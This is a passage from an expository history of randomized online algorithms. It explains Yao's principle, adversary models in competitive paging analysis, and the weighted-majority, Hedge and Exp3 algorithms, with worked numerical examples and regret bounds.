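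*Calibeating* (2022), which uses the minimax theorem for a related forecasting problem, points out that proofs of this kind show that a rule exists without constructing it. In principle one could find the rule by solving the designer's linear program, but the program has one variable for every deterministic rule, so practical rules have to be found another way. Bit prediction over ten rounds already has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic rules, a number with 308 digits.

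### The order of moves

Nothing in Yao's principle says that a decision-maker needs randomness against a random input. If the distribution is known, the expected cost of a randomized rule is an average over deterministic rules, and at least one of them does no worse than the average. (The Bayesian case against randomization rests on this step.) Randomness is useful because the decision-maker has to commit to a rule before the adversary chooses the input, as the regret under different orders of play shows:

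| Who commits first, and to what | 2 rounds | 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, to a deterministic rule | 1 | 5,000 |
| Predictor, to a randomized rule | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Adversary, to a distribution over sequences | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Adversary, to a single sequence | 0 | 0 |

In the third line, the predictor can reply with a deterministic rule. In the second, it has to randomize to reach the same figure.

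A rule that is optimal against the hardest distribution can still do badly on a particular sequence. Against 10,000 fair coin flips, every rule has an expected regret of 39.9, including follow-the-leader and Cover's predictor. On an alternating sequence, follow-the-leader has a regret of about 5,000.

The principle also does not imply that randomness always helps. In an example from Borodin and Pankratov, someone exchanges savings for another currency over several days, at rates that change unpredictably. A randomized trader might exchange everything on Monday or everything on Tuesday, with equal probability. A deterministic trader can exchange half on each day and be certain to receive the randomized trader's average amount. The best randomized guarantee here is therefore no better than the best deterministic one.

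### When the equality fails

The inequality follows from little more than averaging, but the equality can fail when there are infinitely many choices. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the player with the smaller number loses. If the decision-maker commits first, even to a probability distribution, the opponent can pick a number so large that the decision-maker has less than a 1 percent chance of naming one at least as large. If the opponent commits first, the decision-maker can do the same. Whoever commits first is almost sure to lose, so the two sides of the equation differ greatly.

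*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (Ben-David and Blais, 2020) lists conditions that broadly guarantee equality. Each player's set of strategies must be convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members. The cost must have a suitable shape and vary continuously, and at least one of the two sets must be compact, which rules out strategies escaping to infinity as they do in the number game. The set of all mixtures over a finite list is both convex and compact. Prediction with losses between 0 and 1 has infinitely many inputs, but Gravin and colleagues show that the adversary gains nothing from losses other than 0 and 1, which makes the game finite again.

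### One distribution for every error level

The hardest distribution of inputs also depends on which cost the matrix records. For algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question and may sometimes be wrong, Yao's principle gives a distribution as hard as the worst case for each permitted error rate, but a distribution that is hard at one rate can be trivial at another.

Ben-David and Blais illustrate this with a question about a string of bits, where the cost is the number of bits the algorithm reads. If the first bit is 0, the answer is whether the number of 1s in the next block is odd. If the first bit is 1, the answer is whether most of the bits in a second block are 1s. Let the first block have 101 bits and the second 101², or 10,201.

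An algorithm that skips even one bit of the odd-or-even question may do no better than guessing, so gaining any advantage can require reading all 101. The majority question takes on the order of 10,000 readings to answer reliably, but a single randomly chosen bit gives a slight advantage. A distribution that includes any majority questions allows a slight advantage after reading only two bits. A distribution without them allows a perfect answer after reading about 100 bits, far fewer than a reliable answer requires in the worst case, so no distribution is as hard as the worst case at both error rates.

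Let R be the number of bits that an algorithm has to read to be wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every input. An algorithm has bias γ if it is wrong with probability (1 − γ)/2, so γ = 0 is pure guessing and γ = 1 is certainty. Ben-David and Blais prove that there is a single distribution on which, for every γ, achieving bias γ requires reading at least a constant times γ²R bits. The factor γ² reflects the fact that running an algorithm with bias γ about 1/γ² times and taking a majority vote makes it reliable. An algorithm with a bias of 0.1 on every input must therefore read at least roughly R/100 bits.

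The proof lets algorithms report a degree of confidence, and gives them a score that rewards confidence in the right answer and penalizes confidence in the wrong one. If an algorithm scores at least s on every input, combining about 2/s runs of it gives a reliable answer. The ratio of the number of bits it reads to its score, on its worst input, must therefore be at least a constant times R. Ben-David and Blais then prove a minimax theorem for such ratios, which gives a single distribution on which the ratio is this large for every algorithm. Since an algorithm with bias γ can be converted into one that scores at least γ²/2, it has to read at least a constant times γ²R bits. They prove similar theorems for communication between two parties, for circuits and for quantum algorithms.

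## 1985 to 1994: what the opponent is allowed to see

Yao's principle assumes that the adversary fixes the whole input before the algorithm makes its first random draw. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to ask what changes when the adversary can watch the algorithm run. They used a measure introduced by Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan in 1985, which compares an online algorithm's cost with the lowest cost achievable when the whole input is known in advance. An algorithm is c-competitive if its cost on every input is at most c times this optimum, plus a constant that does not depend on the input. The smallest such c is its competitive ratio. For a randomized algorithm, the definition uses expected cost.

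### Paging

A computer keeps copies of some data pages in a small, fast memory called a cache. When a program requests a page that is not in the cache (a miss), the computer fetches it from slower memory and, if the cache is full, evicts another page to make room. A paging algorithm decides which page to evict without knowing future requests. Its performance is measured by the number of misses.

If the cache holds K pages, no deterministic algorithm can have a ratio below K. Borodin and Pankratov's proof needs only K + 1 different pages. One of them is always outside the cache, and an adversary who knows the algorithm can work out which one and request it, so every request is a miss. Someone who knew all the requests in advance could evict the page whose next request is furthest in the future, and miss at most once in every K requests. With K = 100 and 10,000 requests, the deterministic algorithm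 misses 10,000 times and the optimal one misses at most about 100 times.

LRU, a common algorithm that evicts the least recently used page, achieves this ratio of K. The proof divides the requests into blocks, each as long as possible without containing more than K different pages. LRU misses at most K times per block, because it never evicts a page already requested in the current block. A block and the first request of the next one contain K + 1 different pages, which do not all fit in the cache, so every algorithm misses at least about once per block.

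A randomized algorithm can do much better if the adversary has to write down all the requests in advance. Amos Fiat and colleagues showed that a ratio of order log K is possible, and Lyle McGeoch and Sleator found an algorithm that achieves exactly the K-th harmonic number,

H_K = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

For K = 100 this is about 5.19, compared with 100 for the best deterministic algorithm.

A simple algorithm called Mark reaches the same figure when only K + 1 pages are in use. It marks every page the program requests. On a miss, it evicts a random unmarked page, and if all pages in the cache are marked, it first erases the marks and begins a new block. With K = 100, a block starts with a miss, when the program requests the one page outside the cache. Mark then evicts one of the 100 older pages at random, so the next unmarked page the program requests is missing with probability 1/100.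 The one after that is missing with probability 1/99, because the missing page is equally likely to be any of the 99 still unmarked. The probability keeps rising in this way to 1/2 for the last page of the block. The expected number of misses per block is therefore 1 + 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2, or H_100, while the optimal algorithm misses at least about once per block.

By Yao's inequality, no randomized algorithm can beat H_K. Suppose each request is for a page chosen at random from 101. Whatever an algorithm evicts, it misses once in 101 requests on average. The optimum misses about once per block, and a block lasts 101 × H_100 requests on average, or about 524. The ratio of the algorithm's misses to the optimum's is therefore about 524/101, which is again 5.19.

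The competitive ratio is a rough guide to how well an algorithm performs in practice. It gets worse as the cache grows, although larger caches have fewer misses. Borodin and Pankratov add that LRU has the same ratio as an algorithm that evicts whichever page has been in the cache longest, even though LRU is far better on real programs, which tend to return to data they have just used.

### Three adversaries

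Mark's ratio of 5.19 depends on the adversary not seeing which pages Mark evicts, because an adversary who sees them can request a missing page every time. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a cache that holds one of two pages, chosen again at random after every miss. An adversary who sees the cache can force ten misses in a row, while one who has to write down all ten requests beforehand succeeds with probability 1/1,024.

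Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues distinguish three adversaries in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, first presented in 1990. All three know the algorithm, but they differ in what they see of its answers (in paging, its evictions). They also differ in how they serve the requests themselves, which matters because the algorithm's cost is compared with the adversary's.

| Adversary | What it sees before each request | How it serves the requests | Lowest possible ratio for a 100-page cache |
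|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | None of the answers | At the lowest cost, knowing all requests | 5.19 |
| Adaptive online | All earlier answers | One at a time, before the algorithm answers | 100 |
| Adaptive offline | All earlier answers | At the lowest cost, once all requests are known | 100 |

As with regret, watching the play helps the adversary only if the algorithm is randomized.

The paging algorithm RANDOM, which evicts a page chosen uniformly from the whole cache, shows why the adversary's own misses matter. Suppose there are 101 pages and the adversary always requests the one that RANDOM has just evicted. RANDOM then misses on every one of 10,000 requests, and each request is effectively a random choice among the 100 pages other than the previous one.

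An adaptive online adversary has to decide which page to leave out of its own cache without knowing what RANDOM will evict later. Each request is for that page with probability 1/100, so the adversary misses about 100 times. An adaptive offline adversary waits until the end, then leaves out whichever page went unrequested the longest. A block lasts 100 × H_100, or about 519, requests on average, so this adversary misses only about 19 times. RANDOM's ratio is therefore 100 against the online adversary and about 519 against the offline one. LRU's ratio against the offline adversary would still be 100.

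No algorithm can achieve a competitive ratio below 100 against adaptive online adversaries. The proof compares the algorithm with 100 caches that each lack a different page and together lack every page except the one last requested. The adversary again requests whatever page the algorithm is missing. Exactly one of the 100 caches misses on this request and evicts the previously requested page to make room, so the caches again lack every page except the latest. Over 10,000 requests they have 10,000 misses between them, or 100 each on average. At least one cache therefore has no more than 100 expected misses, and the adversary can run it without knowing the future.

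Past draws are especially revealing when an algorithm uses very little randomness. In an example from Borodin and Pankratov, parcels arrive one at a time, and the algorithm must immediately load or reject each one, aiming to load as much weight as possible within a limit of, say, 100 kilograms. It tosses a single coin at the start to choose between loading everything that fits and waiting for one parcel of at least 50 kilograms. On any fixed sequence, it loads at least a quarter of the best possible weight on average, whereas no deterministic algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction.

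An adaptive adversary can learn the result of the coin toss by sending a 1-kilogram parcel and seeing whether the algorithm loads it. If the algorithm does, the adversary sends a 100-kilogram parcel, which no longer fits. If the algorithm rejects the first parcel, the adversary sends nothing more. The algorithm loads half a kilogram on average, while the optimal load averages 50.5 kilograms.

The oblivious adversary is the natural model when decisions don't affect the input. Borodin and Pankratov point out that paging is less clear-cut, because a program can change its behavior depending on whether its requests hit or miss the cache. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks used information about cache misses to read protected memory.

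### Why randomization does not help against the offline adversary

Ben-David and colleagues study what they call request-answer games, in which the adversary and the algorithm take turns. The adversary makes a request, and the algorithm picks an answer from a finite list before the adversary makes the next request. The cost depends only on the sequence of requests and answers. They prove (Theorem 2.1) that if some randomized algorithm is c-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is c-competitive too.

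In the proof, a position in the game is the record of all requests and answers so far. The adversary has won if the algorithm's cost exceeds c times the optimal cost for the same requests, plus the permitted constant. A position is winning if the adversary can force this result within a fixed number of further requests, whatever the algorithm answers.

The starting position cannot be winning for the adversary. If it were, the adversary would have a strategy for choosing requests that defeats every deterministic algorithm. A randomized algorithm is a probability distribution over deterministic ones, so its expected cost would be more than c times the expected optimum, contradicting the assumption that a c-competitive randomized algorithm exists.

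Suppose the adversary makes a request in a position that is not winning. At least one answer must lead to another position that is not winning. Otherwise the adversary could force a win after every answer, so the earlier position would have been winning. A deterministic algorithm can always choose such an answer, so it never reaches a position in which the adversary has won, and its cost stays within the limit.

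The proof works only if the list of answers is finite. With infinitely many, the adversary might be able to win after every answer but need 10 more requests after one, 1,000 after another, and so on without limit. No fixed number of requests would then guarantee a win from the earlier position.

The theorem guarantees that the deterministic algorithm exists, but finding it may require looking ahead through all possible continuations. Deng and Mahajan found a game in which a computable randomized algorithm is 1-competitive while no computable deterministic algorithm has any finite ratio. But for a class of games that includes paging with a finite number of pages, Ben-David and colleagues construct a deterministic algorithm whose ratio exceeds c by as small a percentage as desired.

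For decades the theorem gave researchers little reason to study randomization against adaptive offline adversaries. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020) prove in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries* that the theorem can fail in a distributed setting, so randomization may help there even against this adversary. The deterministic algorithm in the theorem's proof requires the whole position before each answer, so presumably separate processors that each see only part of it can't use it.

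### From randomized guarantees to a deterministic one

Theorem 2.2 connects the three adversaries. If an algorithm G is c-competitive against every adaptive online adversary, and a possibly different algorithm H is d-competitive against every oblivious adversary, then G is c × d-competitive against every adaptive offline adversary.

To prove this, let an adaptive offline adversary choose the requests while a helper serves them as they arrive, using H. Together they form an adaptive online adversary, so G's expected cost is at most c times H's. The requests depend on G's random draws but not on H's, so H's guarantee for requests fixed in advance still applies, and its expected cost is at most d times the optimum. G's expected cost is therefore at most c × d times the optimum. This bound can't be improved in general. With RANDOM as G, c is 100, d is 5.19, and the offline adversary achieves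 a ratio of 519.

By Theorem 2.1, there is then also a deterministic algorithm with a ratio of c × d. An algorithm that is c-competitive against adaptive online adversaries does at least as well against oblivious ones, so we can always take d to be at most c, which makes the deterministic ratio at most c². For example, suppose K repair vans answer calls from fixed points around a circle, and the goal is to minimize the distance they travel. A randomized algorithm by Coppersmith and colleagues has a ratio of 2K, so a deterministic algorithm with a ratio of 4K² exists. With ten vans, the ratios are 20 and 400.

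The result also limits how much randomization can help against adaptive online adversaries. If the best deterministic ratio for a problem is 400, no randomized algorithm can have a ratio below 20 against them. There is no such limit against oblivious adversaries, as Borodin and Pankratov show with a game in which the adversary reveals bits one at a time and the algorithm guesses each next bit, winning a large prize if at least one guess is right. If the adversary fixes 11 bits in advance, ten random guesses win the prize with probability 1,023/1,024. A deterministic algorithm never wins it, and the prize can be arbitrarily large.

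### Why the theorem does not apply to regret

These results seem to contradict the earlier ones on regret, where a randomized rule keeps its expected regret near 40 over 10,000 rounds even against an adaptive adversary. The outcome depends on whether the adversary can still decide the loss from a choice after seeing it. The benchmark doesn't explain the difference, because the best single action and the offline adversary's way of serving requests are both chosen only after the game ends.

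In paging, evicting a page does harm only if the program requests that page again soon, and an adaptive adversary sees the eviction before deciding whether to request it. In the regret game, the adversary must set each round's losses before seeing that round's draw, so it can't change an action's loss after the action is drawn.

The adversary in the bit-guessing game can be adaptive in two ways. If it sees each guess before choosing the corresponding bit, it can make all ten guesses wrong, and randomization is useless. If it sees all earlier guesses but must write down each bit before the player guesses it, random guessing again wins with probability 1,023/1,024.

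The proof of Theorem 2.1 fails in the second version because the deterministic algorithm in the proof picks a safe answer after seeing the request. In the regret game, it would have to pick a safe action before seeing the losses. If action A is about to have a loss of 1 and action B a loss of 0, only B is safe, and if the losses are swapped, only A is safe. A decision-maker who doesn't know which case it faces therefore can't use the strategy from the proof.

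An adversary who could see the current draw before setting the losses could make a randomized rule lose every round, just like a deterministic one. (Adversaries whose later losses depend on earlier actions raise a further problem, even when they can't see the current draw.)

The same distinction decides whether learning is possible in a problem studied in *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). In each round several answers are acceptable, but the learner finds out only one of them and never learns during the game whether its own answer was acceptable. In one example, the possible answers are the whole numbers from 1 upward, and exactly one is unacceptable in each round. If the game lasts 10,000 rounds, the learner can guess a random number from 1 to 10,000 each round. If the adversary cannot see the guesses, each is wrong with probability at most 1/10,000, so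 the learner makes at most one mistake on average.

If the adversary sees the guesses after each round, it can make all of them wrong. It reveals a number above 10,000 as acceptable each time, then declares at the end that the unacceptable number in each round was the one the learner guessed, which nothing it has revealed contradicts. Other ways of randomizing don't help much, because with infinitely many numbers the adversary can always reveal one that the learner was very unlikely to guess. Shao and colleagues also prove that if the adversary has to reveal all the acceptable answers in every round, seeing past guesses makes no difference to whether learning is possible. Under that rule, the adversary has to fix each round's losses before the learner draws its guess, as in the regret game.

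In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) find a similar gap in a mathematical model of language generation. An adversary announces strings from an unknown language one by one, and after each one the algorithm has to produce a new string from the same language. With the strings numbered in order of importance, the algorithm's performance can be measured by the share of them it produces before the adversary announces them. An adversary who sees the algorithm's past answers can hold this share to 1/2, essentially by always announcing the lowest-numbered string that neither side has used. Randomization doesn't help, because the adversary can see each draw before responding to it.

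If the adversary must fix the order of its announcements in advance, the best achievable share rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent on average. In the simplest case, where the language is already known, the algorithm divides the strings into blocks and puts each block in random order. Whenever the adversary announces a string, the algorithm answers with the first unused string from the same block. In a block of 100, the algorithm outputs an average of at least 62 strings before the adversary announces them, whatever order the adversary has fixed.

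Even an adversary that commits to its choices in advance can sometimes make them depend on a random draw. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the adversary writes down two choices, 1 and then 0, and a program reads the next one whenever it needs a decision. The program tosses a coin. After heads, it needs only one decision, so it reads the 1. After tails, it first needs an unimportant decision, which uses up the 1, so the important decision is 0. The important decision therefore always matches the coin, even though the adversary never sees the toss. Chen and colleagues developed a formal logic for tracking which random draws can affect later choices in this way, and used it to verify a paging algorithm.

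## 1989 to 2002: randomized hedging by weighted actions

The minimax theorem guarantees that randomized rules with low regret exist, but it gives no practical way to compute them. In 1989 the computer scientists Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth presented a simple method that keeps a weight for every source of advice and reduces that weight whenever the advice is wrong. The randomized version of the method has a much better guarantee than the deterministic one, though people later disputed what this proves about randomness.

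### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, study yes-or-no predictions. In each round, n experts predict the answer, the decision-maker also predicts, and then the correct answer is revealed. An expert can be a person, a program, or one of several copies of a program with different settings. The decision-maker doesn't know which expert is good, but wants to make only a few more mistakes than the best one.

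If one expert is never wrong, the decision-maker can follow the majority of the experts who have made no mistakes so far. Each time this majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts are eliminated. With n experts, the decision-maker therefore makes at most log₂ n mistakes, which means at most nine with 1,000 experts. But if every expert is sometimes wrong, this method eventually eliminates them all.

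Weighted majority reduces an expert's influence instead of removing it:

1. Give every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round, predict the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight.
3. When the truth is known, halve the weight of every expert who was wrong.

Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, proves that the number of mistakes M is at most 2.41(m + log₂ n), where m is the number of mistakes the best expert makes. The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at n. Whenever the decision-maker is wrong, the experts who were wrong hold at least half of W. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes W is at most n(3/4)^M. The best expert's own weight is (1/2)^m, and W can't be smaller than this. Therefore

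(1/2)^m ≤ n(3/4)^M,

and taking logarithms gives M ≤ (m + log₂ n)/log₂(4/3), where 1/log₂(4/3) is about 2.41. If the best of 1,000 experts makes 100 mistakes, weighted majority makes at most 264, however many rounds there are.

### The factor of 2

The penalty of one half is arbitrary. If the algorithm multiplies the weights of mistaken experts by some other number β between 0 and 1, the same argument gives

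M ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln n) / ln(2/(1 + β)).

As β approaches 1, the factor in front of m falls toward 2, while the term for the number of experts grows. A mild penalty is therefore better in a long game, where m is large.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2 relative to the best expert's mistakes. If one expert always predicts heads and another always predicts tails, an adversary can make the rule wrong in all T rounds, while one of the experts is wrong at most T/2 times. This applies to weighted majority too, which is the same as follow-the-leader in this case because it always follows the expert who has made fewer mistakes.

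A factor of 2 is a serious weakness when the best expert is mediocre. If that expert is wrong in 3,000 of 10,000 rounds, a guarantee of about 6,000 mistakes is worse than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin.

### From a vote to a probability

In the randomized version, the decision-maker picks one expert with probability proportional to its weight and follows that expert's advice. If experts holding a fraction F of the total weight are wrong, the decision-maker is wrong with probability F.

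The difference is largest when the vote is almost evenly split. If slightly more than half of the weight is on the wrong answer, the deterministic version makes one mistake, while the randomized version makes about half a mistake on average. Both versions reduce the total weight by the same amount, so they gain the same information about the experts.

Charikar's proof is again short. With penalty β, the total weight in round t is multiplied by 1 − (1 − β)F_t, which is at most e^(−(1−β)F_t). The fractions F_t add up to the expected number of mistakes E[M], so the final weight is at most n·e^(−(1−β)E[M]). It is also at least β^m, the weight of the best expert. Taking logarithms gives

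E[M] ≤ (m ln(1/β) + ln n) / (1 − β).

The following table compares the two guarantees for 1,000 experts, the best of whom makes 1,000 mistakes.

| Penalty β | Deterministic: most mistakes | Randomized: most expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,433 | 1,400 |
| 0.75 | 2,206 | 1,178 |
| 0.9 | 2,188 | 1,123 |

As β approaches 1, the factor in front of m now falls toward 1 instead of 2. Littlestone and Warmuth conclude that the randomized version's long-run error rate can get as close as desired to the best expert's.

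Drawing an expert is also more practical than voting in some cases. Charikar points out that the experts may be whole algorithms whose outputs are hard to combine by voting, but the learner can always pick one and follow its recommendation.

### Hedge

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extend the method from right and wrong answers to any losses between 0 and 1. They introduce it with a gambler who keeps losing at the races and decides to let his friends bet for him. He divides his money among them according to how well they have done, hoping to do nearly as well as if he had given it all to the luckiest friend. Their algorithm is called Hedge. For a decision-maker who has to pick one of K actions, it works like this:

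1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, draw an action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. When the losses are known, multiply the weight of each action i by e^(−ηℓ_t(i)), where ℓ_t(i) is its loss in that round.

An action with a total past loss of L has a weight of e^(−ηL), where η is the learning rate, so the probabilities depend on the differences between the totals. If there are two actions whose totals differ by 1 point and η = 1, the action with the lower loss has a probability of 73 percent.

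The three-round example from the beginning shows the calculation, again with η = 1:

| Round | Probability of A | Probability of B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| Total | | | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.36 |

The best action is B, with a loss of 0.9, so the expected regret is 0.46.

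### The regret bound

Freund and Schapire adapted their proof from Littlestone and Warmuth. A later version by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi has a better constant. It uses the total weight as a "potential", a number that links the algorithm's loss to the best action's loss.

Let L_t(i) be the total loss of action i after t rounds, and let

W_t = Σ_i e^(−ηL_t(i)),

so that W_0 = K. Let L* be the total loss of the best action at the end of the game. Its final weight is e^(−ηL*), and the other weights are positive, so

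ln W_T ≥ −ηL*.

For the upper bound, consider how the total weight changes in one round. If p_t(i) is the probability of action i, then

W_t / W_{t−1} = Σ_i p_t(i) e^(−ηℓ_t(i)).

The right side is the average of e^(−ηX), where X is the loss of an action drawn by Hedge. Write h_t for the average of X itself, which is Hedge's expected loss in round t. An inequality known as Hoeffding's lemma states that

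ln Σ_i p_t(i) e^(−ηℓ_t(i)) ≤ −ηh_t + η²/8.

The inequality follows from viewing the left side as a function of η. At η = 0, its value is 0 and its slope is −h_t. Its second derivative is always the variance, under some set of probabilities, of a loss between 0 and 1, so it is at most 1/4. The left side is therefore at most −ηh_t + η²/8.

Adding up the inequality over all T rounds gives

ln W_T − ln K ≤ −η Σ_t h_t + η²T/8.

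Combining this with the lower bound on ln W_T and dividing by η gives the result:

Σ_t h_t − L* ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

The left side is Hedge's expected regret. The right side is smallest when its two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln K / T), and the bound is then

√(T ln K / 2).

For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the best learning rate is about 0.0235 and the bound is about 59. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions, to 186 for a thousand and 263 for a million.

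*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) proves that no algorithm can improve the constant in this bound when K and T are both large. The proof considers experts who predict by tossing coins, so each expert's number of mistakes has a standard deviation of √T/2. The best of K experts is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below the average, which amounts to √(T ln K / 2) fewer mistakes. With only two actions there is some room for improvement, since the lowest regret any rule can guarantee over 10,000 rounds is about 40.

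### Choosing the learning rate

On the alternating sequence, where follow-the-leader has a regret of about 5,000, Hedge's regret is easy to compute exactly. In round 1, Hedge picks each action with probability 1/2 and has an expected loss of 0.25. From round 2 on, one action always leads by half a point, so its probability is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.0235/2)) ≈ 0.50294.

The leader then has a loss of 1 and the other action a loss of 0. Hedge's expected loss over the remaining 9,999 rounds is therefore 9,999 × 0.50294, or about 5,028.9, for a total of 5,029.1. Always choosing B would have lost 4,999.5, so the expected regret is about 30. The adversary can exploit Hedge's preference for the leader in every round, but the preference is so weak that this raises the expected loss by only about 0.003 each time.

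The remaining half of the guarantee covers the opposite kind of sequence, where one action is better throughout and Hedge is slow to commit to it. If A always has a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0, Hedge starts with even odds and needs a few hundred rounds to more or less abandon A. This also costs about 30 points. Other learning rates reduce one of these costs and increase the other:

| Learning rate | Regret on the alternating sequence | Regret if A always loses 1 and B 0 | Guarantee |
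|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 693 | 694 |
| 0.0235 | 30 | 30 | 59 |
| 0.1 | 125 | 7 | 132 |
| 1 | 1,225 | 1 | 1,251 |

At very high learning rates, Hedge picks the leader almost every time and inherits follow-the-leader's weakness.

An adversary can also combine the two patterns by alternating the losses for 9,800 rounds and then giving A a loss of 1 and B a loss of 0 in each of the last 200. With a learning rate of 0.0235, Hedge's expected regret is then about 58, so the bound of 59 is almost exact for this rate.

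The best rate depends on T, which the decision-maker may not know. One solution is to restart Hedge in periods of increasing length, tuning the rate for each period. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this multiplies the bound for known T by about 3.4. They get a smaller bound by lowering the rate gradually, to √(8 ln K / t) in round t. That bound is roughly double the one for known T, or 118 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

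Knowing that some action will have a low total loss helps much more. If L̃ is a known upper limit on the best action's total loss, Freund and Schapire's choice of learning rate gives a regret of at most √(2L̃ ln K) + ln K. With two actions and L̃ = 100, this bound is about 12.5.

Hedge can be slow to react when the better action changes partway through the game. Suppose B is better by 1 point in each of the first 5,000 rounds and A is better by 1 point after that. Hedge keeps choosing B almost until the end, because B's total is still lower. Its regret stays small because the best single action does badly on this sequence too. Littlestone and Warmuth's variant of weighted majority handles such changes by keeping weights from falling below a threshold, so an expert who starts doing well can recover quickly. If a different expert is best in each of s periods, the variant's mistakes are at most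 a constant times the sum of s log n and the total mistakes made by each period's best expert during that period.

### Hedge in a repeated game

Freund and Schapire also use Hedge to play games such as matching pennies and rock, paper, scissors. The best single action against the moves the opponent actually made does at least as well, on average, as the player's optimal mixed strategy. Hedge's average loss per round therefore exceeds the value of the game by at most √(ln K / (2T)). In 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, which has a value of 0.5, Hedge's average loss is at most 0.506.

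Hedge can also take advantage of a weak opponent in matching pennies, which the optimal mixed strategy, tossing a fair coin, can't do. If the opponent guesses heads 6,000 times and tails 4,000 times, tossing a fair coin loses 5,000 rounds on average, while always showing tails loses 4,000. Hedge loses at most 4,059 on average, without knowing the opponent's habits in advance.

### Adaptive adversaries and bad luck

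The proof holds however the adversary chooses the losses, and Hedge's probabilities in each round depend only on past losses. The bound of 59 therefore applies even if the adversary gives a loss of 1 to whichever action the decision-maker played in the previous round. Freund and Schapire also allow the losses to depend on Hedge's current probabilities.

The adversary still must not see the current draw, because it could then make Hedge lose every round. The inequality would still hold, but it bounds only the sum of the averages h_t, not the actual loss.

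Even when the draw is hidden, the actual loss can differ from the sum of these averages because of luck. In each round, the difference between the actual loss and h_t is zero on average, whatever has happened before, and its possible values span a range of at most 1. The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far a sum of such differences can drift. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

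√(T ln K / 2) + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

Over 10,000 rounds with two actions, the extra term for δ = 1 percent is the 152 mentioned earlier, so the regret is below about 211 with 99 percent probability. For δ = one in a million, the extra term is 263 and the regret bound is about 322, still far below the 5,000 that an adversary can force on any deterministic rule.

Both terms grow like √T, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that this happens with probability 1 in an endless game if Hedge lowers its learning rate over time as described above. A rule with this property is called Hannan consistent, after James Hannan.

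### When only one loss is visible

Hedge requires the losses of all actions, so it doesn't work under bandit feedback, where the decision-maker sees only the loss of the action it played. For example, a shop that shows each visitor one of several advertisements learns whether the visitor clicked on that one, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

In 2002 Peter Auer and colleagues published an algorithm for this problem called Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". It uses the probabilities of its own draws to estimate the losses it can't see. If the algorithm picks action i with probability p(i), its estimate of that action's loss is

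ℓ(i)/p(i) if it played i, and 0 if it did not.

Suppose A has a loss of 0.6 and Exp3 plays it with probability 0.2. The estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3 when Exp3 plays A and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.6, the true loss. Exp3 then updates its weights as Hedge does, using the estimates in place of the true losses. Randomness has a second use here, which is to gather information about every action, since always playing the same action would give no information about the others.

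The original algorithm also reserves a small share of its draws for trying actions uniformly at random, but the regret of a simpler version without this step is easy to derive. The potential argument works as before, except that the estimates can be much larger than 1, so Hoeffding's lemma no longer gives a useful bound. A replacement is the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for all x ≥ 0. The cost of reacting to the losses in each round then becomes η/2 times the average of the squared estimates, weighted by the probabilities. An action's squared estimate is ℓ(i)²/p(i)² with probability p(i), so its mean is ℓ(i)²/p(i). Multiplying by p(i) and adding over the K actions gives at most K. The expected regret against an oblivious adversary is therefore at most

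(ln K)/η + ηTK/2,

which is √(2TK ln K) at the best learning rate. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 167, compared with 59 for Hedge. The gap widens with more actions. For a hundred, the bounds are about 3,035 and 152.

Much of this gap is unavoidable. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report that, when there are at least as many rounds as actions, no rule can guarantee a regret below √(TK)/20 in some bandit problems. Exp3's bound depends on T in the same way, and its dependence on K differs only by a factor of √(ln K).

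### Making the estimates less erratic

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, warn that Exp3's regret varies greatly from one run to the next. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.001 and a loss of 1. In most rounds its estimated loss is 0, but when Exp3 plays it, the estimate jumps to 1,000. With two actions and the learning rate used above, this single draw reduces the action's weight to about 1/4,000 of its previous value, and Exp3 may then go a long time without playing a good action.

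This also complicates the guarantee against adaptive adversaries. Exp3's probabilities depend on its own past draws, because those draws determine which losses are revealed. The calculation above still bounds its expected loss relative to any action fixed in advance. But with an adaptive adversary, the draws can affect which action turns out best, and a separate bound for each action does not bound the expected regret against that best action.

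Two variants of Exp3 have bounds that hold with high probability. Exp3.P, which Auer and colleagues introduced in the same 2002 paper, gives every action a minimum probability so no estimate can become too large. Exp3-IX, a later algorithm, instead divides the loss by p(i) + γ, where γ is a small positive number. With γ = 0.01, the estimate of 1,000 in the example falls to 91. Adding γ makes the estimates slightly too low on average but far more stable.

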